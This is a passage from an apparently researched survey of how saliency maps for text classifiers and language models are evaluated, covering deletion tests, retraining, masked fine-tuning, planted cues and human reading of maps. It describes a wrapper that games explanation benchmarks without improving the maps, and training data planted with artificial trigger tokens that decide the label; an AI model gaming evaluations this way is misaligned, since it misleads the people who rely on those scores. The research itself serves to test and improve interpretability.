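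For BERT on SNLI, this training raised accuracy on partly deleted inputs by as much as 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets.

The researchers then measured how good a score a search could reach. Their random search runs the model on up to about 1,000 random subsets of the words and keeps the subset with the best score. The table gives its results in percentage points of confidence, for ordinary BERT models and for those trained on partly deleted text.

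| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, changed training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, changed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |

On SNLI, random search found subsets of the text on which ordinary BERT was slightly more confident than on the full text. This is like input reduction, except that the condition is to keep the model's confidence instead of its label. After the changed training, the best subsets that random search found lowered the model's confidence by an average of 15.38 points. A more directed search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a subset and keeps the improvements, did only slightly better, with an average drop of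 14.16 points.

This is more encouraging than Feng and colleagues' finding that training on random cuts did not make the reduced inputs longer. But input reduction depends only on the predicted label, and a model can lose 15 points of confidence without changing that label.

Sufficiency changed much less on the other four datasets. In these, the model answers a query about a document, and Hase and colleagues never removed words from the query. A model with the whole query and up to half of the document may have all the evidence it needs, so negative sufficiency doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. Comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets, by as much as 24 points on BoolQ.

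The gap in sufficiency between LIME and integrated gradients on SNLI also shrank, from almost 24 points to about 6. LIME's score got worse, from 20.00 to 27.08, while that of integrated gradients improved from 43.76 to 32.91. Someone who tested the two methods only on ordinary models would have had a much stronger preference for LIME.

Hase and colleagues take these changes as evidence that out-of-distribution inputs distort the scores. That is probably true in part, but the changed training also produces a different model. A classifier trained on fragments may learn to use several clues where an ordinary one relies on a single clue, so its confidence should fall less when that clue is deleted. We can't tell from the comparison whether the scores changed because the measurement improved or because the model changed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, and the researchers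 say they can't guarantee that their training removes that effect.

Random search had better sufficiency than LIME, one of the usual attribution methods, in nine of the ten comparisons across the table's datasets, though it uses no theory of importance and simply tries subsets until one scores well. People who want sufficiency from a map could search for it directly, but few people would want the resulting map for an ordinary SNLI model.

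### Removing words and retraining

Another approach is to delete the highlighted words from the training texts as well. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An evaluator computes a map for every example in the dataset, removes the highest-scoring parts of each, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. The new model was trained on inputs with gaps, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed parts contained information the new model couldn't replace.

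ROAR's results depend on the data as much as on the model. Suppose every positive review contains both "great" and "superb", and a classifier uses only "great", so a faithful map highlights that word. After the evaluator removes "great" everywhere and retrains, the new model learns to use "superb" and is just as accurate, so the faithful map fails the test. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until all redundant inputs are gone.

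Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, addressed this with a recursive version of the test. They mask some of the highest-scoring words, retrain, and use the new model's maps to choose the next words to mask. In the example, the second round of maps would highlight "superb", and masking it would finally lower accuracy. They compared four importance measures on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and LSTM-based models, and found that a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. A good grade for integrated gradients on one classifier is therefore weak evidence that the method is faithful on another.

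Retraining has other drawbacks. The evaluator must train a new model at every level of deletion, and the original ROAR paper repeated each training run five times. The positions of the deleted words can also reveal the label. If a method tends to highlight the first word of negative reviews and the last word of positive ones, the new model can learn to predict the label from where the gap is. Its accuracy then stays high, and the map looks worse than it is. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions the same problem for missing pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR's scores linked to how blurry a map is.

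Most importantly for a developer, the retrained models are different from the model whose prediction needs explaining. If that model relies on a bad shortcut, a retrained one may rely on something else.

### Models that accept gaps

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid retraining by preparing the classifier for masked text during fine-tuning, much as Hase and colleagues do. They leave half of each batch intact and mask the other half, drawing a new masking rate between 0 and 100 percent for each text. They then test the same model they would deploy.

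They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets and report no loss of performance on intact text, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. To check that the models had learned to handle masked words, they masked every word in the input. This leaves only the text's length as evidence, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. The models trained with masking met that baseline, but ordinary RoBERTa classifiers fell below it.

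The researchers also ran a statistical test that compares a model's internal activations on masked texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. They masked words in the order given by each attribution method, because the resulting gaps might differ from random ones. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. The researchers point out that passing doesn't prove the inputs are familiar to a model, because a test of this kind can only detect unfamiliar ones.

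The test masks a map's top-scoring words, computes a new map, and repeats until every word is masked. It compares the model's performance along the way with its performance under random masking. The table gives the average gap on SST-2 in percentage points. A higher number is better, and a negative number means the map was worse than chance at finding important words. Absolute word scores ignore the sign.

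| Method | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Plain gradient (L2 norm) | | 12.2 |

Signed scores have an advantage in masking tests because masking only the words that support a label leaves the opposing words in place, so the model may switch to the wrong answer. Masking words by absolute score removes evidence both for and against the label.

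Signed gradient × input did slightly worse than chance on a model trained to handle gaps, so the method itself is probably weak, at least on short reviews. Zafar and colleagues had found it no better than chance at changing the predictions of an ordinary BERT classifier when they blanked out tokens. The strangeness of the blanked texts could explain that earlier result, but it is a much less convincing explanation for a model trained to handle them.

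The success of leave-one-out and beam search is less informative. Leave-one-out scores a word by masking it, and beam search looks for the masking order that does the most damage. They score best on a masking test partly because they already measure the effects of masking. This is a good reason to use them to study what happens when words are removed, but it doesn't show that they capture everything else a reader might mean by importance.

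Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also suggest that training with masking makes some gradient maps more faithful. On SST-2, the plain gradient achieved 26.1 percent of the best possible score in the recursive retraining test and 40.4 percent in their new test. They acknowledge that both the model and the test differ between these figures. They did not use the new test to measure the same maps on an ordinary classifier, because they consider it invalid there.

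That position has since become part of a definition. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs about its own model, call an attribution faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as replacing words with a mask. There are two conditions:

- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within a chosen tolerance.
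- Validity: training covered these interventions, so the model has learned how to respond to them.

The language model Steerling-8B learned to restore masked words in pretraining, so masking meets the validity condition. Masking would not meet it for an ordinary BERT classifier fine-tuned only on complete reviews, so under this definition no deletion test could show that the classifier's map is faithful.

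The definition is useful because it requires anyone who calls a map faithful to name the changes the map should predict. But agreement with those changes can show almost nothing. Steerling's input scores, for example, match the effect of masking any single word on the logit because they are computed by masking each word in turn. Agreement is a demanding test only for changes the program hasn't already tried, such as masking two words at once. In the earlier "not good" example, the leave-one-out scores match the effect of deleting either word alone but not the effect of deleting both.

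Validity is also a matter of degree, because a model trained on millions of randomly masked texts may still respond oddly to an unusual combination of gaps. An auditor of an ordinary classifier may need to know how the model in use responds to the broken text that people send it, and the rule excludes that question.

### Better grades for the same maps

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the ERASER scores of BERT classifiers without improving the saliency maps. Their method exploits the fact that a complete text, its highlighted words alone, and the text without those words look quite different from each other.

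A second BERT model was trained to distinguish complete texts, inputs containing only the highlighted words, and inputs with those words removed. For the last two, it was also trained to recognize the original classifier's predicted label. Based on the second model's output, a wrapper program returns the original classifier's prediction for a complete text, a confidence of 1 in the predicted label for the highlighted words alone, and a confidence of 0 in that label when those words are missing. When the second model makes no mistakes, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency reaches 1, the highest possible value.

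On a set of film reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 92.4 with or without the wrapper. The combined score rose from 0.07 to 0.80 for attention maps, from 0.18 to 0.74 for integrated gradients and from 0.37 to 0.82 for LIME. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, LIME's score rose from 0.16 to a perfect 1.00. F1 fell slightly on two other datasets because the second model sometimes mistook a complete text for a fragment.

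Hsia and colleagues also graded maps that highlighted words at random. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the wrapper raised the combined score of random maps from −0.29 to 0.47. LIME without the wrapper scored 0.07. (The paper also gives figures for random maps on the film reviews and BoolQ, but they are the same to two decimal places in every column, so one set is probably a copying error.)

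The wrapped classifier's confidence does drop to almost nothing without the highlighted words, so one could argue that the scores are accurate for that classifier. This is another form of the objection about trained models. But the response to deletion may reveal little about an ordinary prediction, because the wrapper passes a complete review straight to the original classifier, which computes its label exactly as it did before.

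Such a wrapper would have to be built deliberately, but a company seeking a high leaderboard rank could train a model toward the same behavior. Ordinary training also doesn't constrain how confident a model is on fragments of text.

A test called EVAL-X is meant to avoid the problem by using a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues also scored well on this test with a method that uses no information about how the classifier reached its prediction. They took the label that the classifier predicted for a film review and highlighted the ten words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator predicted the correct label from these words 83.7 percent of the time. With 100 words it reached 92.4 percent, almost matching the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5 percent. Words typical of positive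 reviews are real evidence that a review is positive, so EVAL-X may be a reasonable test of whether a map justifies a label, but it doesn't test whether the map describes the classifier.

### Grading maps of large language models

Two studies from 2026 apply deletion tests to larger models, and both find that a choice in the test's design can affect the result more than the map does. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a "soft" form of sufficiency. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score sᵢ, which must lie between 0 and 1, instead of keeping a fixed share of top words. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text, and the model's output hardly changes.

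They demonstrated this with IMDB reviews and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In this version of the test, higher is better.

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |

Random scores won this comparison because they kept about four times as many words. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a map's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

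(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. With α = ½, for example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The order stays the same, but the expected number of words kept rises from 1.11 to 1.7. Adjusting α this way lets every method keep the same amount of text, and the evaluator repeats the comparison for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

With the amount controlled, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency across five datasets, both for Llama and for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. But on comprehensiveness, random scores beat attention on average with Llama and the plain gradient with Mistral. On SST-2 with Mistral, they beat all eight real methods, including Huang and Chan's own. Even on sufficiency, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context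 or the methods rank the top words badly. Their test also removes a word by setting its embedding to zero, which was one of the more disruptive choices for the BERT models that Hase and colleagues tested.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares two ways of removing tokens from an input. One deletes them, and the other replaces each with a word from another example, excluding words that would suggest a label. For each map, Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 20 percent of the tokens, then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that the map beats at preserving the prediction, so a map no better than random selection should score about 50.

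One example is the text "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" highlighted. The map wins 92 percent of the time when the other words are deleted, leaving "gorgeous seductive", but 68 percent of the time when the gaps are filled, giving "gorgeous a seductive an".

They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on film reviews, textual entailment and news topics. The largest gap was for the attention maps of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on entailment, where the win rate was 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with filling. On short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points in favor of deletion, and on long IMDB reviews filling usually gave the higher rate. In 5 of 28 comparisons, the choice between deletion and filling determined whether an attention map met the 55 percent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence.

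With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50 percent, and 14 of these involved gradient maps. Basu and Chakraborty describe them as worse than random, but half of the 18 had rates between 45 and 50 percent, so many of these maps were close to useless rather than actively misleading.

The comparison with random selections is the most useful part of the method, since raw scores can look impressive for any map. A side experiment on the written reasoning of ten larger models removed whole sentences instead of words. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95, a high score, because removing almost any sentences damaged the output. The chosen sentences had a win rate of only 19 percent against random selections.

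The wording of the prompt can also change the grade. With GPT-2 on SST-2, the win rate of attention maps ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 percent across five prompts. GPT-2's accuracy with one of these prompts was 52 percent, close to guessing, so some of the grades are for maps of a model that could barely do the task.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two methods of removal and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the map. They regard agreement as strong evidence, as when the attention maps of a Qwen model on entailment scored 77.3 percent with one method and 77.5 percent with the other. Agreement is certainly better evidence than a single score, but neither "gorgeous a seductive an" nor "gorgeous seductive" resembles a film review, and two tests that both use strange text could agree because they share that flaw.

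## Can saliency maps reveal a known cue, and do people read them correctly?

In a deletion test, researchers infer which words mattered from how the model responds when words are removed. They can avoid this inference by deciding in advance which words will matter. Bastings and colleagues added made-up tokens to training texts to indicate the label. They confirmed that the trained classifiers relied on these tokens, then counted how often each attribution method ranked them at the top. For BERT, ranking by gradient length placed nearly all of them at the top, but the same method did much worse for an LSTM.

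### Planting a rule

Bastings and colleagues used three rules, all built from tokens that never occurred in the original texts:

- Single token: "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" gives away the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first gives the label.

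The last two rules imitate shortcuts like "3 out of 10" in a film review. A reader can learn little about the reviewer's opinion from the "3" alone or from the same words in another order.

To plant a rule, the researchers copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and changed each label to the one the rule required. The copies made each dataset 20 percent larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts and left their labels unchanged. This made it harder for a model to treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

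They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts with planted tokens, the classifiers were right at least 99.7 percent of the time. Classifiers of the same design trained only on the original data scored 50 percent on these texts, so nothing else in the texts gave away the label. Planting a rule lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of at most 0.6 points.

The experiment tested BERT and an LSTM on SST-2, IMDB and Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that rank in the top position for the single-token rule, or in the top two for the other rules. Average rank is how far down the ranking one must go to find every planted token.

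### Which formulas found the tokens

The table shows precision in percent, averaged over the three datasets. Integrated gradients starts from mask tokens for BERT and from zero vectors for the LSTM, and explains the logit for both.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| BERT, LIME | 99 | 75 | 75 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 80 | 57 | 60 |
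| BERT, gradient × input | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 77 | 51 | 53 |
| LSTM, LIME | 100 | 78 | 77 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 100 | 78 | 86 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 100 | 60 | 87 |

Random scores for the LSTM had a precision of 10 percent or less, so even the weakest methods did better than chance. But no method was best for both models. The L2 norm of the gradient ranked first for BERT and last for the LSTM, while gradient × input ranked last for BERT and was perfect on the LSTM's single-token rule. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy.

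Methods that did well on a simple rule also didn't always do well on a slightly harder one. For the LSTM on IMDB, gradient × input had a precision of 100 percent with a single token, 81 percent with an ordered pair and 35 percent with a token in context. The L2 norm had a precision of about 50 percent for the LSTM on both two-token rules, which suggests that it usually ranked only one of the two tokens highly. With ordered pairs on IMDB, a developer would have had to check 50 tokens on average to find both. Someone who saw only "#0" highlighted would probably conclude that "#0" decided the label by itself.

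The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For BERT on SST-2's ordered pairs, it was 71 percent with mask tokens, 31 percent with zero vectors and 14 percent with padding tokens. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME did improve with more altered copies. For BERT with a single token in the toxicity data, going from 100 to 1,000 copies raised its precision from 67 to 98 percent.

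### A score that is always zero

The most striking difference came from how the same gradient vector was turned into a score. For BERT with the single-token rule, taking the vector's L2 norm gave 99 percent precision on every dataset, while averaging its components gave 41 percent.

This happens because BERT subtracts the average of each token vector's components from that vector before the first layer. Adding the same small amount to every component therefore can't change the output, so the components of the gradient must sum to zero. In exact arithmetic, every token would score zero, so the ranking presumably reflects rounding errors. These errors tend to be larger where the gradient is larger, which would explain why the planted token still came first so often. The published figures support this explanation. In a two-label classifier, the gradients of the logit and of the probability should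 rank the tokens identically, but with this formula their precision differed by a few points.

Gradient × input may have failed on BERT for a similar reason. BERT also rescales each vector to a standard size. If the researchers took the gradient at the vector that enters this step, making that vector longer or shorter would not change the output, so the score would again be zero. That would explain why integrated gradients from a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine tests, however many steps it used.

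The ranks also suggest that gradient × input gave the planted token a large score nearly every time, but often with the wrong sign. On SST-2, it ranked the single planted token first 29 percent of the time, yet the token's average rank was 17. In the other texts its rank must have averaged about 23, which is near the bottom for texts of around 20 tokens (BERT splits some words, so its count is a little higher).

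Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried to find single tokens planted in SST-2 and succeeded only 12 to 13 percent of the time. They had averaged the components, and Bastings and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the weakness of that averaged score. The result is therefore weak evidence against gradient maps in general.

### How far the good results reach

Precision close to 100 percent is a strong result, but for an unusually easy kind of cue. A planted token decides the label by itself or with one other token, whereas an ordinary review contains many words that each matter a little. That may be why the L2 norm did only somewhat better than a random order in Zafar and colleagues' deletion test on ordinary SST-2 sentences.

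*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) makes the general objection that results on data with a known answer may not carry over to real data. The planted tokens are also new to BERT, so their gradients might be large partly because the tokens are unusual. The token-in-context rule offers a way to check this, because the model should ignore "#0" when it appears without its partner, and a good map should then leave it uncolored. Precision doesn't measure this, because it uses only texts where the rule applies.

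Each result also comes from a single training run, and every task classifies English texts into two labels. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend their procedure more than any one formula. A developer who suspects a certain kind of shortcut can plant a similar one in the same model and data, then use whichever method finds the planted shortcut.

### Planted cues in large language models

Researchers don't yet seem to have repeated this test with saliency maps of large language models. The closest recent work, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), inserts neutral phrases into prompts for Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B to examine whether the models' own written explanations are accurate. It points out that a phrase that influences one model may be noise to another, so each model needs its own test set, which would matter for saliency maps too.

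Saliency maps for models of this size are still tested by altering the input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method for tracing influence through the intermediate text a model writes. The method beat a simpler way of combining the same attributions in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by an average of 11 percent. The scores come from perturbing the prompts of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, so they share the weaknesses of deletion tests.

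Researchers could plant a rule in a language model of this size by fine-tuning it on texts with an artificial token. They could then check its accuracy with and without the token and compare the saliency maps with the rule. It would be harder to show that the model hadn't also picked up other clues from its much larger pretraining data.

### What a score can't say about a small change

Finding a planted token shows that a method can work on one trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues asked what a score guarantees about a model when nobody knows the answer in advance. They considered whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when one input changes slightly from its current value and the others stay fixed.

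They prove that for some methods, a user can't answer this any better than by guessing. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear. This means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the short range in question.
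- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior near the input with straight-line pieces farther away.

Integrated gradients and SHAP (the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP) meet the first two conditions, and ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the last.

A function f of one variable shows why the theorem holds. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Since there is only one variable, its score under completeness must be f(1) − f(0). Each row of the table describes a different model.

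| f(x) from 0 to ½ | f(x) above ½ | Score at x = 1 | Effect of slightly raising x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 1 | output rises |
| 2x | 1 | 1 | no change |
| 4x | 3 − 2x | 1 | output falls |
| −x | x − 1 | 0 | output rises |

The first three models have the same score, but a small increase in the input affects their outputs in three different ways. The first and last models both have a slope of 1 at the input but have different scores. Bending the function between the baseline and the input can produce any score without changing the function near the input. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because a model may depend on only one of them.

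Suppose a user sees a score of 1 and has to decide whether the output is rising or falling. A user who answers "rising" with probability p is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the third. The two success rates add up to 1, as they would with a coin flip. According to the theorem, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total.

A positive score therefore doesn't imply that strengthening the input would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the model ignores the input, though people commonly read maps this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival, a conclusion the scores alone can't support.

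### Where the theorem stops

The theorem is a worst-case result, which shows that misleading models exist in a rich class but not how often training produces one. If the user knows that the model is linear, all the usual methods reveal its behavior exactly, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere.

But even for a simple model, the slope and the score can have opposite signs. One example is the family f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The score is (a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. The signs therefore disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 percent of the time.

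Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but not on text. They checked whether attribution methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

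The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient always gives the right answer for a small enough change. But Madsen and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on Steerling-8B, object that people usually have larger changes in mind. This is especially true of text, because replacing a word like "great" with any other word is never an infinitesimal change.

Someone auditing a text classifier is more likely to ask what would happen if the review said "good" instead of "great". Integrated gradients from a mask token compares "great" with the mask, so it doesn't determine the effect of switching to "good". It can show the effect of masking a word, but only if the words act independently. In the "not good" example, "good" had a score of 0 although deleting it changed the output.

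None of this prevents an auditor from running the model on the changed text. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach too. Suppose the output can't change more than L times as fast as the input, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Testing n random points never raises a false alarm, and finds a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

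For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92 percent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together, and the estimate for ten inputs is about 20,000. Swapping one word for another takes one more run, so for a specific question about one word, the direct test usually takes less computation than the map.

Evidence from inside a language model also suggests that attribution methods recover the size of an effect more easily than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for 116 internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers extract from a model. It compared each feature's score with the effect of changing that feature's strength. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients scores correlated weakly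 with the size of the effect (0.256), and their correlation with its direction (−0.054) was indistinguishable from zero.

### How people read the colors

Even an accurate map can mislead if readers misread its colors. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this with 50 crowd workers. Each worker saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words in different shades of red, and believed that the colors explained a sentiment classifier. The worker rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

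The researchers colored the words at random, so long words were no more likely to be dark than short ones. This let them separate the effect of a word's color from the effects of the word itself. There is no correct rating for a given shade, but two words of the same shade should get similar ratings if people read only the color.

Color had by far the strongest effect, so people did largely understand the maps. But other things also influenced them:

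- Ratings rose with a word's length up to about eight letters, then fell. A longer word has a larger colored box.
- Words with strong positive or negative meanings got higher ratings than neutral ones of the same color.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings drifted upward over the 150 sentences.

The effect of a word's meaning is the most worrying for debugging, because readers tend to discount the map when the model relies on something senseless, which is when a developer needs it most. One worker rated a red period only 3 because it was unclear why a period would matter. Some of the other effects are more reasonable. For example, many workers judged each shade against the rest of the sentence, which can be the right way to read a map because software often adjusts the colors of each text separately.

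A second experiment had 25 German speakers rate German sentences, supposedly for a fact-checking model. Word length affected ratings again, but they leveled off at around 15 letters instead of falling, perhaps because German words are longer. A word's position in the sentence affected ratings only in this experiment. The third experiment, with 60 new participants, used real scores from integrated gradients, and word length still affected the ratings.

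The third experiment also compared displays. Replacing the colored background with a bar above each word removed the effect of word length, because every bar had the same width. Adjusting the colors to cancel the measured biases removed the drift over time but introduced a new distortion related to word length. Bars seem the better choice, although most of the other biases remained.

### Neighboring words

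People also read words in groups. If a map colors "New" and "York" differently, the color of "New" may affect how a reader judges "York". *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. It analyzed ratings from 64 people who saw random colors and 36 who saw SHAP scores.

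When the colors were random, a darker left neighbor made a moderately colored word seem more important if the two words formed a common phrase. If they were unrelated, a darker neighbor on either side made the word seem less important by contrast. So two words with the same score can look different because of the words next to them.

The second group's results only partly matched. With SHAP scores, the only statistically significant neighbor effect was from the right neighbor within a phrase. Jacovi and colleagues suggest this is because SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other, whereas random colors don't. The smaller sample may also have contributed. Neighbors probably influence readers, but the evidence is too inconsistent to say by how much, and their effects were much smaller than that of the word's own color. Word length, by contrast, had a significant effect with both kinds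 of scores, as in all three earlier experiments.

### From reading a map to using it

These experiments measured how people perceive a map, not whether it helps them predict or correct the model. A person could read every color correctly and still not know what the model would do with a slightly different text.

Under the ordered-pair rule, the label depends on whether "#0" comes before or after "#1". A perfect map highlights both tokens in either order, so it doesn't show that their order matters. A developer would have to notice the pattern across many maps or move the tokens and run the model again. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts.

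Planted rules would also be a good way to test whether saliency maps help developers. Researchers could give developers a classifier with a hidden rule, show maps to only half of them, and record who finds the rule, who predicts the model's errors and who fixes the model. High precision on a planted token isn't enough to show that maps help, because, as Chaszczewicz points out, people usually inspect maps by eye, and even a perfect metric wouldn't show that they draw the right conclusions.
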